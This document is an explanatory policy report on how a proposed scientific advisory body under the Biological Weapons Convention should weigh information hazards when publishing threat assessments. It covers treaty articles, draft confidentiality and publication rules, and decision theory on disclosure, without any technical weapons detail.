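# Information hazards in published scientific assessments under the Biological Weapons Convention

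## The treaty, the proposed science body and the publication problem

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), an international treaty in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons. About 190 countries, known as States Parties, belong to it. Since 2022 they have been negotiating the creation of a scientific body to advise them on developments in biology, and in neighbouring fields such as artificial intelligence, that could make such weapons easier to build or easier to guard against. The body's experts would have to write down what worries them, and anyone who read their reports, including someone who wants a weapon, would learn the same thing. Specialists call this kind of danger an information hazard. How much the body should publish is therefore a matter of security as well as good administration.

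### What the treaty bans and what it lacks

A yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Biological weapons and health security threats*, describes a biological weapon as bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things produce) combined with a mechanism that delivers them to inflict harm. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, the treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans their use. SIPRI counts 190 States Parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) gives 189 as of December 2025.

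Article I, the core of the treaty, covers any biological agent or toxin that a state holds in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventive, like a vaccine). It doesn't list forbidden germs, so whether a state may hold an agent depends on the purpose. A hospital may keep botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but a government that stocks the same toxin far beyond any medical or protective need breaks the treaty.

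Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, note that the Convention's definition, because it is based on intent, stays comprehensive when science produces things that nobody foresaw around 1970. The drawback is that cultures, equipment and published papers look much the same whether their purpose is lawful or not. The definition also means that scientific advisers cannot simply add names to a list. They have to judge what people have newly become able to do, and stating that reveals more than a list of names would.

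The BWC has no inspectors to check whether States Parties comply. In the 1990s, negotiators began work on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks halted in 2001. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, says in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call the treaty weak because it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification. He adds that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. In a message to States Parties on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty has no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

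States Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold a Review Conference about every five years. It takes decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block one. Between Review Conferences, they hold a three-day Meeting of States Parties each year, which deals largely with budgets, organisation and progress towards universal membership, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The treaty's secretariat is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a handful of UN officials in Geneva. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, has a full organisation with its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

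Article XII obliges the Review Conference to take new scientific and technological developments into account. For advice on these, States Parties have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations, according to the International Science Council (2025). They also held annual expert meetings on science. Revill and colleagues relay many complaints about these meetings from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies: delegates fixed the topics up to five years ahead, non-specialists talked too much, invited scientists described their field without explaining what it meant for the treaty, and specific questions from governments went unanswered.

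Meanwhile, the number of countries whose researchers published academic articles on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 in 2018, according to figures collected by Revill and colleagues. The number of authors rose from 664 to 14,652. No delegation can keep up with this much research by reading journals, and the treaty's officials have no regular contact with most of these authors.

### The proposed Advisory Mechanism

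At the end of 2022 the Ninth Review Conference agreed "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would review relevant science and advise States Parties. The conference set up a Working Group, open to all States Parties, to recommend how the mechanism should work, but did not create the mechanism itself. The group has seven subjects, ranging from verification to assistance, and decides by consensus. States Parties are also negotiating a second mechanism, for peaceful cooperation in biology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said at a meeting in August 2026 that the conference's main achievement had been to break a 21-year deadlock. According to the United Nations transcript, he called the two mechanisms a first step towards a solid institutional framework. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the Working Group's tenth session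 for 7–11 December 2026, the last before its mandate ends. The next Review Conference is due in 2027.

The fullest published plan is in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), parts of which delegates have since revised. It proposes a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism (the Advisory Mechanism) with two standing bodies and temporary groups for particular questions.

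The Review Group, the larger standing body, could have some 190 members, because every State Party may nominate one expert. They would meet for four days a year to make a broad first review of topics that States Parties had assigned. The much smaller Reporting Committee would hold two three-day meetings a year to develop findings and recommendations on the same topics. Its members would serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Candidates may come from universities, research institutes, industry, and defence and military organisations. When a narrow question needs closer study, a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outside specialists, could take it up. All these bodies would adopt their texts by consensus and record minority views.

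This two-tier arrangement settles an old argument about who should take part by combining a Review Group open to all with a smaller committee. When Revill and colleagues surveyed States Parties, 39 of the 42 that replied wanted some systematic review of science, but 23 preferred limited participation and 12 an open-ended model. The treaty then had 183 members, and the researchers warn that the replies are illustrative, not statistically representative. Delegates set the committee's size at "up to 25" in February 2026, according to Guthrie's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026). The OPCW's scientific board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and UNIDIR has presented it to BWC delegates as a source of lessons.

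In the 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee prepared the annual report to States Parties. According to CBW Events, negotiators agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would instead report to States Parties each year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. The Advisory Mechanism would have no power to decide policy, and its mandate would lapse unless a later Review Conference renewed it. The 2025 draft adds three full-time posts to the Implementation Support Unit to support the work.

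Under the draft terms of reference, the experts are to advise on developments that "could pose a significant risk for purposes contrary to the Convention", as well as on benefits, governance and education. This creates the publication problem, because they cannot carry out the mandate without naming risks. The likely subjects are serious. Opening the August 2026 session, the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and spoke of both new security challenges and opportunities for medicine.

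### Why publication is a problem

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, a family might tape a note to their front door telling a courier that they are away until Sunday and that the key is under the flowerpot. The note is accurate and the courier needs it, but a burglar could use it too.

Dual-use research is research that people do for legitimate purposes but that others could use to cause harm. For example, if a consumer magazine tests how long various bicycle locks hold out against bolt cutters and publishes the results for cyclists, thieves can read them too.

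Dual-use research and information hazards overlap, but "dual-use" describes a piece of research, while an information hazard arises from communicating information. The difference matters here because the Advisory Mechanism's experts would read and compare other people's work and judge what is important, rather than run experiments. Publishing that judgement can be hazardous even if every underlying fact is already public. A reader with bad intentions may gain from seeing scattered findings in one place, or from learning which of them experts take seriously.

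The bicycle lock example also shows why it is hard to decide how much detail to publish. If the magazine prints only that some locks are weak, neither thieves nor cyclists gain anything. If it names the model that fails, owners can replace it, but thieves also learn which bicycles to look for. The magazine could also print the tool and the exact technique, but owners hardly need those details.

Experts writing for the BWC would face a similar choice with far more at stake. Governments can't act on a statement as general as "AI is changing biology". To revise an export-control list, tighten the rules for ordering synthetic DNA or pay for a new diagnostic test, officials need to know which capability has changed, roughly by how much and how soon it will matter. Much of that information could also help someone choose between routes to a weapon, but leaving it out could make the assessment useless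 to the governments that asked for it.

How serious this conflict is depends on what limits attackers. If their main difficulty is carrying out a plan, an assessment that describes what has changed and what governments should do, but omits how an attack would be done, would be useful to governments and give attackers little help. Most of the dilemma would then go away. But if their main difficulty is choosing a plan, that same level of detail would be dangerous. The risk also depends on what attackers could find elsewhere, since withholding a summary that any competent biologist could compile from journals in an afternoon would protect very little.

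Leaving useful detail out of reports would also do the most harm to the governments with the fewest alternatives. A state with its own biodefence laboratories and intelligence services does not depend on a committee in Geneva, but many others have no such alternative. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that many BWC delegations work with limited personnel and resources, and Guthrie mentions several that have just one person available most of the time. The International Science Council argues for a dedicated mechanism partly because it would inform all States Parties, whatever their national scientific resources.

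Potential attackers may also include States Parties. The treaty has no verification system, so members cannot be certain that all the others comply with the ban. Every member may send an expert to the Review Group, including any that violates the ban.

### Three separate decisions about openness

States Parties can decide separately how open to make the experts' discussions, the report to States Parties, and the version published online. Calling the whole science body "open" or "closed" conflates these decisions. The 2025 draft already treats the three differently: the experts meet in closed sessions, governments receive a regular report, and findings "may be posted online".

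Closing the discussions lets experts speculate aloud, including about things that might work and that none of them would put in writing, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether governments are pressuring the experts. The report to States Parties determines what officials can act on. Restricting it to governments would not reliably keep it secret, because it would still go to some 190 capitals and pass through many hands. The online version reaches scientists, companies and journalists who might correct an error or change a risky practice, but it is also available to everyone else.

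If the UN webcast the experts' meetings, restricting their report would achieve little, but a closed meeting can still produce a public report. The negotiations over the rules are fairly open. The chair began one of the August sessions, recorded in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, by reminding delegates that the meeting was public and live on UN Web TV, though much of the bargaining that week took place privately in small groups.

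The type of report also affects the information hazard. CBW Events reported that in February 2026 some delegates spoke of "substantive" reports and others of "factual" ones, without defining either term. Guthrie took "substantive" to mean a text with conclusions and recommendations, and "factual" to mean a shorter summary of the discussion and the differing views in it. A factual report may be the more cautious choice politically, but it could well be the worse one for information hazards, because a summary of what the experts said has to include technical reasoning that a recommendation can often leave out. Minority views raise the same difficulty. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in 2026 argued that recording dissent openly in a final report is legitimate and often more useful than hiding it. That is sound advice in general, but two experts who disagree about whether a technique works will find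 it hard to explain why without describing the technique.

### What the evidence can show

Nobody can directly test how much the Advisory Mechanism should publish, because it does not exist yet and nobody can count the attacks that a published warning prevented or encouraged. Each kind of indirect evidence available bears on a different part of the problem.

Theory can identify the conditions under which a warning does more good than harm, but cannot establish whether those conditions hold in biology. The treaty and the draft rules set out what the experts may publish and who decides, but not what the experts would choose to write. National advisory boards offer evidence closer to practice. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), for example, has advised on whether journals should publish particular pieces of dual-use research. Its decisions show how informed people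 weigh a real manuscript, though the effects of the opposite advice remain unknown. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a working example of scientific advice under a weapons treaty, although chemistry is a different science and the OPCW is a much stronger institution. Published international assessments show how much detail experts thought safe to include, but do not reveal who used it.

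The main source on attackers' behaviour is the record of past weapons programmes and terrorist groups. It is the only evidence of what such people took from public sources, but the cases are few and most predate today's tools. Experiments can partly make up for these limits. Researchers give beginners written instructions or an AI system and measure uplift, meaning how much better they then perform, using harmless stand-in tasks instead of weapons. Existing and proposed access rules show how a custodian can let some readers see what others cannot. It is harder to tell whether such rules would hold among 190 governments that do not all trust one another, and experience in other fields is only a partial guide.

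## Theory of when publishing a warning does more good than harm

The value of a published warning depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from it. Philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and biosecurity researchers have each studied part of this comparison, but few had a treaty body in mind.

### Hazards that remain without technical data

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the term "information hazard" its usual definition and listed about thirty types. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wanted only to catalogue the harms that true information can do. He did not weigh them against its benefits, so his list helps identify risks but cannot determine what to withhold. Four of the types matter for a body that writes about biological threats.

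A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something is possible can also help later developers, because they then know that the goal is achievable.

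An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a good one, and anyone who singles out a few promising ways shortens the search. He concludes that the better defenders become at concentrating on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their findings are to an enemy.

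A template hazard arises when information provides a model to imitate. Bostrom's examples include bad role models and a firm's working methods that a competitor copies. In a threat assessment, the equivalent would be a case history showing how a past weapons programme divided its work and the order in which it solved its problems.

An editor who removes sequences and laboratory methods deals with data hazards but leaves most other information hazards in place. For example, the sentence "Experts now regard this route as the most worrying" can be hazardous even though it contains no technical information. Visible deletions can also do harm, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

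### Who gains from a given fact

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, object to treating information hazards as a choice between openness and secrecy. How open to be depends on who might use the information as well as what it contains. They suggest asking how much a fact adds to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and one piece matters less when many others are missing. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. It may be a technique with broad uses, or the practical skill to carry one out, rather than an experimental result.

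Lewis and colleagues add that information is especially dangerous when it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. The hazard also changes over time. For example, a fact that nobody can exploit today may become dangerous once a technique gets cheaper. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when experts are unsure how hazardous something is, because underestimating the danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

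Whether publishing a warning does more good than harm can depend on the number and skill of potential attackers. If the only plausible attackers are a few highly capable ones, publishing an easily discovered fact does little damage, because they probably know it or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing the same fact may do more damage, because most of them may never discover it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "Goldilocks zone" to describe the people who benefit most from a publication, who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

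Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who wrote mainly about AI research, argue that a scientific insight is most useful to people who could almost have reached it unaided, while a ready-made tool helps people with much less skill. A committee report would contain judgements rather than tools. By this reasoning, governments should worry less that it would instruct amateurs than that it would help a competent group choose a direction.

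Informed people can apply such tests to the same facts and still disagree. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so others feared that someone could also make smallpox resistant to vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise create something dangerous by accident. Some critics answered that the finding could only endanger society. Another Australian group thought the result was predictable, and some experts thought the paper had done a service by prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the worst case was so severe that raising the alarm needed a stronger justification.

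### Collecting and ranking public facts

Aggregation can create a hazard from facts that are harmless, or nearly so, separately. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, describe how Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public information in 2003 to map the fibre-optic network of the United States. No single record he used showed where the network was weakest, but the finished map identified its critical choke points. That made it useful both to attackers and to companies, which could see where they depended on one another and how they could cheaply reduce the danger.

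Published facts can become more useful to an attacker when they are combined. An assessment that brings together nine known facts may make a tenth, which looked trivial in its own journal article, the most sensitive in the report. Experts therefore can't clear a text just by checking whether each sentence is already public, and somebody has to read the whole document as an attacker would.

Ranking adds a considered opinion about which facts matter, which may not exist anywhere in the literature. Governments want such opinions. In 2016 the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to study the risks of synthetic biology. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the resulting framework was meant to help experts set priorities among possible concerns and identify bottlenecks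 and barriers. Defenders need to know which bottlenecks remain so they can watch for their disappearance, but people planning an attack would want the same list to decide where to focus their effort.

An assessment can rank responses instead of threats. A recommendation such as "extend licensing to this class of equipment first" still hints at what worries the experts, but it reveals less than a ranked list of attack routes and is closer to what a ministry needs.

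### When one person can decide for everyone

In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published the result. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism at the time, and each had kept it secret. The journalists believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny, and they judged that exposing this was worth the risk of helping countries that wanted the bomb.

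*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people could each publish the same information, all want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publication would help. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the information is published. The more people there are, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is badly wrong.

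In their model, the true value of publishing is negative if publication does net harm, and each person's estimate of that value includes a random error. If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking publication worthwhile, the probability that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. Four people then have roughly a 50% chance of publishing something they should not, and five have a 58% chance. The formula gives 99% for 25 people, the maximum size of the proposed Reporting Committee.

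Bostrom and colleagues point out that the bias reverses when every member must agree, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome. If a detail has a true value of +1 and 25 people can each veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 99%. These figures exaggerate the problem for a real committee, whose members discuss the evidence and often share the same training, so their errors are not independent. Even so, the committee's consensus rule would tend to keep useful warnings out of the main text. A minority view could have the opposite effect if its author alone chose the wording and included a detail that everyone else wanted to omit.

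Bostrom and colleagues discuss remedies including pooling information, taking a majority vote and following an existing institution's rules. A vote works well in the model because it follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. Someone who can't consult the others can require a higher estimated value before publishing alone. Under the model's assumptions, that estimate should exceed 0.54 when two people could publish, and 1 when four could. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later reply, builds on this idea, arguing that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem.

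The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends such independence in general. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, but suspect that people remember the successes better, and that strong pressure to conform once kept unilateral action rare. A committee writing a weapons assessment has a further reason to be careful about acting alone, because it can publish withheld material later but can't take back anything it has published.

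### When disclosure helps defence

Computer specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military tradition holds that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor, concluded that both of these conflicting slogans are often wrong and built a model to explain when each applies.

In Swire's model, the effect of disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it improves the defence. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four resulting cases. Disclosure is better for open-source software, because many programmers can repair a flaw that attackers would probably have found anyway. Secrecy is better for military defences, because an army that announced where it had laid its mines would help the enemy and learn little in return. Some facts are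 already public, so disclosing them helps neither side much. Disclosing others helps both sides a great deal, which Swire calls "information sharing".

How well secrecy works depends largely on whether attackers can practise. Hackers can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure, so hiding its design gains little time. Secrecy works better against a first attack. Biological defence looks more like the military case in this respect, because nobody can easily test a country's disease surveillance repeatedly until a method gets through.

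Other conditions in Swire's model favour openness. Disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching the attackers, and when no chain of command can order them to act. These conditions describe some 190 governments, and the laboratories, hospitals and companies within them, fairly well. Biological warnings therefore tend to fall into the difficult case where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders.

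Shevlane and Dafoe explain why experience with software is a poor guide here. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and the repair removes the problem completely and installs automatically on millions of computers. Attackers are also quite likely to find the flaw on their own. The argument for disclosing a flaw is weaker when these conditions don't hold, as with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and said that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

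The difficulty can be even greater for pathogens. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. Publishing an insight into how to make a pathogen protects people mainly by helping scientists develop a defence, so that benefit is lost if no defence can be developed. They say publication may be justified for a disease that scientists could develop an effective treatment for in reasonable time. The case for publishing the same insight can therefore change as medicine improves.

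Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes, so Shevlane and Dafoe would have each researcher ask which decision the whole field should follow.

Publishing a warning can still be justified when it helps an attacker. The political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel modelled a government and a terrorist group searching for the same weaknesses, which the government wants to repair and the group wants to exploit. In their model, releasing general information speeds up both searches. If the government and the wider society make better use of the information than the terrorists do, releasing it lowers the expected losses. Their best example is the fingerprint system at American borders. Two academics used public data on fingerprint readers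 to show that a terrorist could get past the system by presenting poor-quality prints. They also showed that scanning more fingers would largely solve the problem, and the programme adopted a version of their solution.

The border programme could change its own procedure, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and may not work. Shapiro and Siegel also thought it highly unlikely that terrorists would be better than a government at searching for vulnerabilities. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a small underground group, but less so if it is a state with its own laboratories, as it may be under the BWC.

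### A rule for including one detail

These arguments reduce to a simple rule. For any one detail, estimate the expected harm that it would avert through better defence and subtract the expected harm that it would add through misuse. Include the detail if the result is positive. In symbols:

Net benefit = H × (p × q × r − d)

H is the harm a successful attack would do, and p is the chance of such an attack if the report omits the detail. The chance that defenders act because of the detail is q, and r is the share of the harm their action would prevent. Printing the detail raises the chance of a successful attack by d.

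Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would do 10,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of happening over ten years, for an expected loss of 100 units. Experts have learned that a shortcut has made one step in producing a weapon much easier. Detail A is a warning that ordinary laboratories will soon be able to do this class of work, with a date. Governments can respond to it by licensing equipment and buying diagnostic tests. Detail B explains how the shortcut works, which adds almost nothing that governments can use.

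| | Detail A: what is changing, and when | Detail B: how the shortcut works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that defenders act on it (q) | 50% | 2% |
| Share of harm their action prevents (r) | 30% | 30% |
| Expected harm averted | 15 | 0.6 |
| Rise in the chance of attack (d) | 0.05 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Expected harm added | 5 | 20 |
| Net benefit of including it | +10 | −19.4 |

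Detail A belongs in the report, but detail B does not. The result for A depends heavily on whether governments would act. If the chance of action falls from 50% to 10%, the harm averted drops to 3 units while the harm added stays at 5, so publishing A would do more harm than good. The break-even chance is about 17%. A warning worth publishing to well-funded ministries can therefore be a mistake if most of its readers have no money to respond.

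Publishing detail B would do more good than harm if defenders could use it. Suppose drug developers need to understand the shortcut to design a treatment, they have a 50% chance of succeeding, and the treatment would halve the harm. Publishing B then averts 25 units of harm and adds 20. The argument that attackers would find out anyway changes the result less than people often suppose. Without the treatment, B still has a net value of −9.4 even if half of the added risk would have arisen without the report, because B helps defenders so little that even a small risk outweighs the benefit.

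The size of the catastrophe, H, does not affect whether publishing does more good than harm, because it multiplies both the expected benefit and the expected harm. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise observe that higher stakes amplify the consequences of disclosure, whether good or bad. The possibility that an attack could kill millions is therefore no argument for or against printing a detail, unless the detail would make an attack worse as well as more likely.

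The existing chance of attack does matter. If p is 0.1% instead of 1%, detail A averts only 1.5 units and still adds 5. This is an example of the attention hazard. A warning is easiest to justify when attackers are already interested in a route and hardest when nobody has thought of it. But governments hope a scientific committee will spot these unfamiliar dangers.

The rule assesses details one at a time, so it misses the risk of combining them unless the experts also apply it to the document as a whole. It also assumes that the attacker keeps the same plan. Shapiro and Siegel show that strengthening one target may send an attacker to the next most attractive one, in which case the true benefit is smaller than the calculated one. The most serious weakness is that nobody knows p or d for biological weapons, even roughly. The experts can still ask who would act on each detail and what that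 person would do differently. If they can't answer, q is close to zero and the detail should be left out of the report, whatever the other values are.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding a detail prevents any defence that depends on it, and can also leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases to prevent misuse, and the journal agreed because there was no antitoxin. Few other groups could then study the toxin or work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings, and an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues take the case as evidence that too much caution about information can hinder risk assessment. A committee that kept its own evidence secret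 would run the same risk, because outside laboratories could not check whether it had overestimated the threat.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a decision was made for security or for convenience. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that guards at nuclear power plants must be able to defeat. Shapiro and Siegel report that it left out some weapons that intelligence assessments had considered a threat, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Public criticism helped push the commission towards stronger action. Governments that receive a conclusion from Geneva without the reasoning would have similar grounds for suspicion, particularly if experts nominated by their rivals had helped write it. Distrust can also lead people to publish what was meant to stay secret, as it did when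 the staff of *The Progressive* decided that the public should know how the hydrogen bomb worked.

Secrecy often keeps information from the people who would have to respond. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials in government and industry, and 67% said that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000. One local official complained that missing details hindered emergency planning but would not discourage a terrorist.

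Sharing information only with those who need to know requires somebody to work out who they are, which is harder than it sounds. Alaska's main telephone exchange was in Seattle, but officials there did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out, so they would not have known to ask for the information.

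## What the treaty and the draft rules say about openness

The Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated around 1970, contains no rule about what scientists may publish. It gives governments duties concerning weapons, trade and cooperation. Four of its articles bear on scientific reports, some favoring openness and others restriction.

### Duties to prevent and duties to share

Under Article III, a State Party must not transfer biological weapons, or agents and equipment for them, to anyone. It must also not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire them. The transfer ban lists only physical things, so the article applies to information mainly through the word "assist", which the treaty does not define. A government that lent a weapons designer to another country's programme would clearly be assisting it. It is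 much harder to judge whether a government assisted if it joined some 190 others in approving a public report and a paragraph in that report later helped somebody make a weapon. The article does not state whether assistance has to be deliberate.

Article IV obliges each State Party to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its control. This could indirectly affect a committee in Geneva, because its experts remain subject to national laws on official secrets and on the export of technical information, whatever the committee's own rules allow.

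Article X favours openness. States Parties undertake to promote "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and each has a right to take part. They must also carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

In principle the articles don't conflict, because Article X covers peaceful uses and Article III covers weapons. This distinction works reasonably well for goods, because an official who receives an order for a fermenter can ask what the buyer wants it for, attach conditions or refuse. But officials can't question each reader of a text published on a website. If the text explains why a vaccine might fail against an altered virus, it informs vaccine developers but may also help someone make a weapon.

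States that favour restrictions can also argue that much of a threat assessment falls outside Article X. Advice on diagnostic tests, treatments and disease surveillance is plainly information "for peaceful purposes", but a judgement about which kind of misuse has become easier is not obviously so. The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 similarly requires requests for help with aid projects to be in line with Article X and consistent with Articles I, II and III. The draft rules for the Advisory Mechanism contain no equivalent sentence about scientific reports.

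Article XII requires the Review Conference to take new science into account, which gives States Parties a reason to want an advisory body. The article doesn't specify who should supply the science, whether governments may consider it between conferences, or whether the public should see it. In 2026, timing became one of the main disputes over the mechanism.

### What the October 2025 draft requires of the experts

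Under Rule 8, the draft's one-sentence rule on confidentiality, the Advisory Mechanism deliberates in closed sessions. The rule covers what people say in those sessions but does not mention working drafts, notes, emails or finished reports. The draft rules also have no system for marking papers by sensitivity or storing them.

Closed sessions would still have a large audience. The Review Group alone could have about 190 members, and the draft provides for interpretation in six languages. The draft also allowed members to attend the group's annual meeting online, which would have made it hard to know who else was listening. On 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, delegates accepted a Russian proposal that both standing bodies meet in person in Geneva. South Korea insisted on keeping the option of informal online meetings for the Reporting Committee.

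Rule 3 keeps observers out of all meetings unless the Advisory Mechanism's chairperson approves them in writing. However, a State Party without an expert in the Review Group may send an observer after giving seven days' notice, and may submit its own expert's views in writing. The rule therefore keeps out journalists, campaigners and most outside scientists, but not member governments that want to hear the Review Group's discussion. States without a member on the Reporting Committee have no such right to attend its meetings.

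Under the draft, the experts "should be required" to disclose conflicts of interest and also to give assurances of confidentiality, "as appropriate". The draft does not include wording for the assurance or specify how long it would last or who decides when one is appropriate. It also does not specify what the assurance would cover, which could be a colleague's remark, an unpublished result or the whole discussion.

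A separate code of conduct, Rule 7, forbids members to use knowledge gained through the Advisory Mechanism "for purposes contrary to the Convention". It prohibits misuse but not disclosure. A member who hears about an alarming shortcut in a closed session and describes it to a newspaper, believing that the public should know, has probably not broken this clause, because the member has not used the knowledge to make a weapon. The disclosure might still break an assurance of confidentiality if the member had given one.

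The code applies to "members" of the Advisory Mechanism. The head of a temporary working group may also invite specialists from universities, companies and other organisations to take part in its meetings. These specialists may know the most about the sensitive subject, but the draft does not make clear whether the code binds them.

If a member breaks the code, the chairperson first tries to settle the matter with that person and, if necessary, with the government that nominated them. The chairperson may then appoint a panel, and the three officers who lead the mechanism can suspend or dismiss the member. Dismissal keeps the person out of later meetings, but they could still disclose what they already know.

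The Review Group, the Reporting Committee and the temporary groups would all adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". The draft does not specify who writes a minority view, how long it may be, or whether anyone can remove a hazardous detail from it. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some delegates at the February 2026 session called for consensus reports, though many of them accepted that a report could set out the experts' differing views. Others worried that overly specific rules on reporting would hinder the experts.

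### Who decides what goes online

Under the draft's publication clause, findings and recommendations "may be posted online", and the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) may distribute them "as appropriate", including to the official contact point in each country. This wording permits publication without requiring it, but the draft doesn't specify who decides. The ISU would presumably do the posting, but its few officials work for all States Parties and would be in a weak position if one government demanded publication and another objected.

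The draft also contains no test for deciding what to publish. It does not require anyone to consider whether a detail would help defenders or how much it would add to public knowledge, or to check whether somebody has read the whole text as an attacker might. It neither creates nor forbids a restricted report. The publication clause mentions only "findings and recommendations", so a cautious official could post the conclusions but withhold the reasoning and the minority views. Another official could read the same words as permission to post everything.

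Other parts of the draft might settle the matter by accident. Every year the Advisory Mechanism's chairperson would give the Meeting of States Parties a summary that includes the Review Group's review, the Reporting Committee's report and the reports of any temporary groups. The UN normally publishes the official documents of such meetings. The Working Group's, for instance, are on the BWC website and in the UN's public document system. "Conference room papers" are a less formal category that includes the successive drafts of these rules. CBW Events notes that such papers do not usually go into the public document system, although the ISU has posted the drafts on the meeting's own page. A clerical choice of document category could therefore strongly affect who reads a warning.

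Suppose the Reporting Committee has agreed on its findings, and the chairperson decides after the meeting that one is too specific. The chairperson has no stated power to remove it. The committee could reconvene and omit it by consensus, or the ISU could decide not to post the report. In either case, any State Party that had seen the finding could put it in a working paper. The draft encourages states to submit working papers on the "opportunities and risks" of new science, and Rule 8 does not apply to those papers.

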